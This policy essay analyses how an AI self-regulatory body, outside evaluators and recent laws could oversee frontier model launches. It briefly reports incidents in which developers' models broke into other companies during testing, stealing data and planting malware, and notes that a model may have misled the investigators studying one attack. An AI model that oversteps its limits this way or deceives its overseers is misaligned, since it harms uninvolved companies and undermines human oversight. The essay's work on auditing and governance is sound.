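Two finance professors exposed the Nasdaq dealers' custom by studying public prices. Nobody outside a developer can study an unreleased model that way. Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public learned that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies only because the developers chose to disclose it. This slightly overstates the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed the attack on its systems. It fits Anthropic better. Its models had broken into three companies, stealing data from one and planting malware in another, and Anthropic found out months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records.

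Regulators missed the frauds at Madoff's firm and Axiom Ince partly because they relied on records the firms supplied. That lesson applies even more strongly to AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, outside testers see only what a company lets them see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in other industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

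Publishing more information is a common remedy in other industries, but it works less well for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that no FINRA examination ever produced a finding that was a national security asset. A report on how to get weapons advice out of a model would be dangerous to publish, and a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would attract foreign spies.

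Tests of AI models also go out of date quickly. The New York Stock Exchange kept an outdated alert setting for nearly a year and a half, a period that could span several generations of AI models. A benchmark no longer distinguishes safer models from riskier ones once every strong model scores near the top, so a member who wants a weak standard may only have to keep last year's test in place. Slow procedures therefore do more harm in AI than in electricity.

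The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license outside evaluators, which it calls independent verification organizations, and require the government to revoke an evaluator's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. This would give evaluators a strong reason to keep their methods current, but if there were only a few evaluators, revoking one license could leave several developers without one.

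### Harm to people who bought nothing

The companies that Anthropic's models broke into couldn't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere, because the harm didn't come from a product they had bought. They were more like the neighbors of a chemical plant than its customers. The chemical industry's record is therefore more relevant to AI than the evidence that clients left accounting firms that received bad reviews.

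The break-ins also happened during testing, although one of the OpenAI models involved was already on sale. A board that voted only on launches would have had no say over how the developers ran those tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

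The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) goes further in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Its rules would treat a company's internal use of a model as deployment, so safety standards would apply before any customer saw the model. An AI self-regulatory body would then have to check safeguards at several points in a model's development, ending with the launch decision.

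### One launch, from submission to appeal

Suppose a board has eight independent members and one member from each of five developers, A to E. A launch needs approval from a majority of the members voting, and a tie counts as a refusal. Developer A submits a model 30 days before its planned release, the period Hassabis proposed. The body's test measures how often testers get past the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and the pass mark is 5 percent. Apart from the 30 days, the numbers are invented.

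| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer A | Submits the model |
| 1–14 | Staff | Get past the safeguards in 24 of 200 attempts (12%) |
| 15–22 | Developer A | Strengthens the safeguards and resubmits |
| 23–27 | Staff | Get past them in 12 of 200 attempts (6%) |
| 28 | Board | A's member steps out, and the other 12 vote |
| 29 | Developer A | Appeals to the supervisor |
| 74 | Supervisor | Decides, if it takes 45 days |

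The second result is just over the pass mark, but 200 attempts are too few to be sure that the true rate is, since it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10 percent. Six independents vote to approve a release limited to vetted customers. The other two independents and all four rivals vote no. Approval needs seven votes, so the launch fails on a 6–6 tie. The rivals could all be sincere, since each can point to a failed test, but nobody could tell sincere votes from self-interested ones.

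If A's member had voted, the launch would have passed 7–6. Recusal removed the most obvious conflict of interest but left four members whose employers are A's rivals and gain from the delay. It also reduced the number of independents those four needed to stop the launch from three to two.

Under Thomas's design, a developer would normally appeal to the board first, but here the board made the decision, so A goes straight to the supervisor. An answer on day 74 would be far quicker than the four years the SEC took on Frank Black's appeal, but it would still come 44 days after the planned launch. By then a rival may have released a competing model. A may also have improved its safeguards again, in which case the supervisor would be ruling on a version that A no longer wants to sell. SAFA would have no supervisor, so a developer in A's position could only sue, leave or ask the same board to reconsider.

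### When rivals approve each other's models

The same four rivals might instead vote yes because their own models will come before the board later. Suppose each developer launches two major models a year, and a month's delay costs the developer $100 million and brings each rival $15 million in extra sales. If every model is delayed by a month, each developer gains $120 million from its rivals' eight delays and loses $200 million from its own two. Each would be $80 million a year better off if they all approved each other's models.

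AI developers could keep pre-launch standards lenient without making an agreement, just as Nasdaq's dealers kept spreads wide through a custom. Five developers who meet every month could learn what to expect of one another even more easily. This leniency has a limit, because a disaster at one company could lead to harsh laws for all of them. But members would have less reason to object to a moderate risk that falls mainly on outsiders.

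The table compares four voting rules in two cases. In the first, the rivals are hostile and six of the eight independents favor the launch. In the second, the rivals are friendly and only three independents favor it. A's own member always votes yes when allowed to vote.

| Voting rule | Hostile rivals, 6 of 8 independents in favor | Friendly rivals, 3 of 8 independents in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 7–6, launch | 8–5, launch |
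| A's member steps out | 6–6, no launch | 7–5, launch |
| A's member steps out, and stopping a launch needs seven votes | 6–6, launch | 7–5, launch |
| Only independents vote | 6–2, launch | 3–5, no launch |

Only the last rule follows the independents' majority in both cases. It is defined to do so, and its result is only as good as their judgment. The table also shows that changing the default from refusal to approval protects A from hostile rivals but does nothing about friendly ones.

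The accountants' record gives some support to both the fear that competitors will judge each other too harshly and the fear that they will be too lenient. Local competitors gave small firms harsher reviews, while the five largest firms reportedly went easy on one another in public. AI developers are more like the five largest firms, because there are few of them and they would judge each other repeatedly. Leniency is also harder to detect, because a developer whose model fails review will complain loudly, but when a board approves a risky model, everyone who knows the details may be content with the decision.

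### Outside testing in 2026

A board could rely less on its members if it had good evidence from outside testers. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk), and send quarterly summaries to the state of the risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

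The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, assessed the law in November in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. It calls the law a critical first step, but says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) was harsher, warning that without a strong requirement for outside checks, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The two assessments largely agree on the main weakness, which is that the law already relies on companies' own safety practices while much of the system for checking them is not yet in place.

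Other states have gone in different directions:

- New York requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* objects that a developer can satisfy this with rigorous evaluators or with consultants who tick boxes.
- Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits, but they don't begin until January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.
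- California passed a second law in September 2026, SB 813, under which the state will designate qualified evaluators by 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) bars an evaluator from accepting pay that depends on its findings, but developers don't have to hire one.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have directed the state to write safety standards. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the amendments that removed this requirement but still called the law premature. The change matters because auditors need standards to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations.

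The FRONTIER Act would make outside evaluation compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Evaluators could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem. But the developer would still choose its evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system, so the evaluator would have to weigh the risk of losing its license against that of losing its client.

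ARI's blueprint comes closer to what worked in Gujarat. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer, and evaluators would rotate. In the final phase, two evaluators would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. ARI thinks no healthy market of evaluators exists yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. Freedman and Hadfield think organizations such as METR and Apollo Research already have the necessary expertise and need only a system that rewards it.

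METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports ARI's caution. The investigators had to read more than 70,000 messages the AI agents had exchanged. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model and took six days instead of the planned two, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is 0.004 percent of the $10 billion that would bring a developer under the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding a funder and a tool independent of the company under investigation.

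None of these laws has yet produced a compulsory audit, so an AI body that opened in 2027 would have little experience to draw on. Trahan was also reworking the federal bill in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add audits of how far AI systems are building their successors.

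### What the remedies cost

A British case suggests that recusal would have to cover far more than A's own member. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Officials agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit the company. He resigned four days after the job became public, saying he didn't want it to distract from the agency's work. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Parliament that during the handover period Clifford also had to stay out of decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. By that standard, all five industry members would have to step out of every launch decision, because stopping one company's model helps the other four companies.

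**An all-independent panel** would do this openly. If each independent has a one-in-ten chance of siding with hostile rivals, and they decide separately, the rivals get the two votes they need about 19 percent of the time. On a panel of five independents, three would have to make the same mistake, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time. In practice, the members would hear the same briefing and might all make the same error. The panel would also lose the industry members' knowledge, as some drug committees did when they excluded experts with ties. Experts without ties are hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie assessment, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the California office that receives developers' incident reports. The European Union has appointed 60 independent experts to advise on AI risks, and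 an American body could draw each panel by lot from a list of that size.

**Letting staff test without the board's approval** would prevent the kind of veto that dealers' committees had at the NASD. ARI gives the example of an invented developer, Unicorn, where government examiners work on site. After two years, they know the company well enough to notice that an evaluation that once took six weeks now takes two, and to ask why. But examiners who spend years inside one company may start to see risks the way it does. ARI would rotate them, which would lose some of that familiarity. The board would also lose some control over spending, since staff could run up large testing bills.

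Sealing information about A's unreleased model would keep it from A's rivals. The panel and the testers would see the full results, while industry members would see only the outcome. But fewer people could then spot a bad test or a lenient decision. Illinois will reduce this problem by having a redacted summary of each audit published and the full report sent to the state. California's SB 813 requires an evaluator that redacts a report to describe and justify what it removed, and to keep the original for five years.

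Unequal treatment of developers would be easier to see if a body published the reasons for its decisions. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Fable 5, but that the government restricted only Fable 5 and never explained why it later lifted the restrictions. A body could publish the pass mark, the result with its margin of error, and the conditions for approval. Anything more detailed might help someone defeat the safeguards or train a model to pass the test. Publishing each member's vote would let developers check who had returned a favor.

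A deadline keeps opponents from blocking a model by delaying its review. OpenAI would let a developer launch without penalty if the government's testers missed the deadline, even because they were short of staff. A developer could then gain by lobbying for a small testing budget or handing over its records late. The clock should therefore stop while the developer is withholding something the testers need. The workload could also grow quickly. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the usual computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or roughly 57 new ones a year. If one team needs 30 days for each model, the body would need five teams, without counting updates to older models.

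**Review by a supervisor** lets a developer appeal a refusal. It could also catch mistaken approvals, which no developer would challenge, if the supervisor reopened a random sample of all approvals. The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders offer a template for appeals. The government must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting an order, and the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. These rules govern orders to stop a model, so Congress would have to adapt them for a body that must approve models before launch.

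Without its own testers, the supervisor could do little more than repeat the body's findings. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for giving one Commerce Department official a long list of duties while saying little about the office that would carry them out. A supervisor can also favor companies for political reasons. Third Way suspects that this explains the different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI, though it offers no proof. Requiring the supervisor to publish its reasons and letting the developer challenge them in court would make such favoritism harder, but a court case could easily outlast the model's time on the market.
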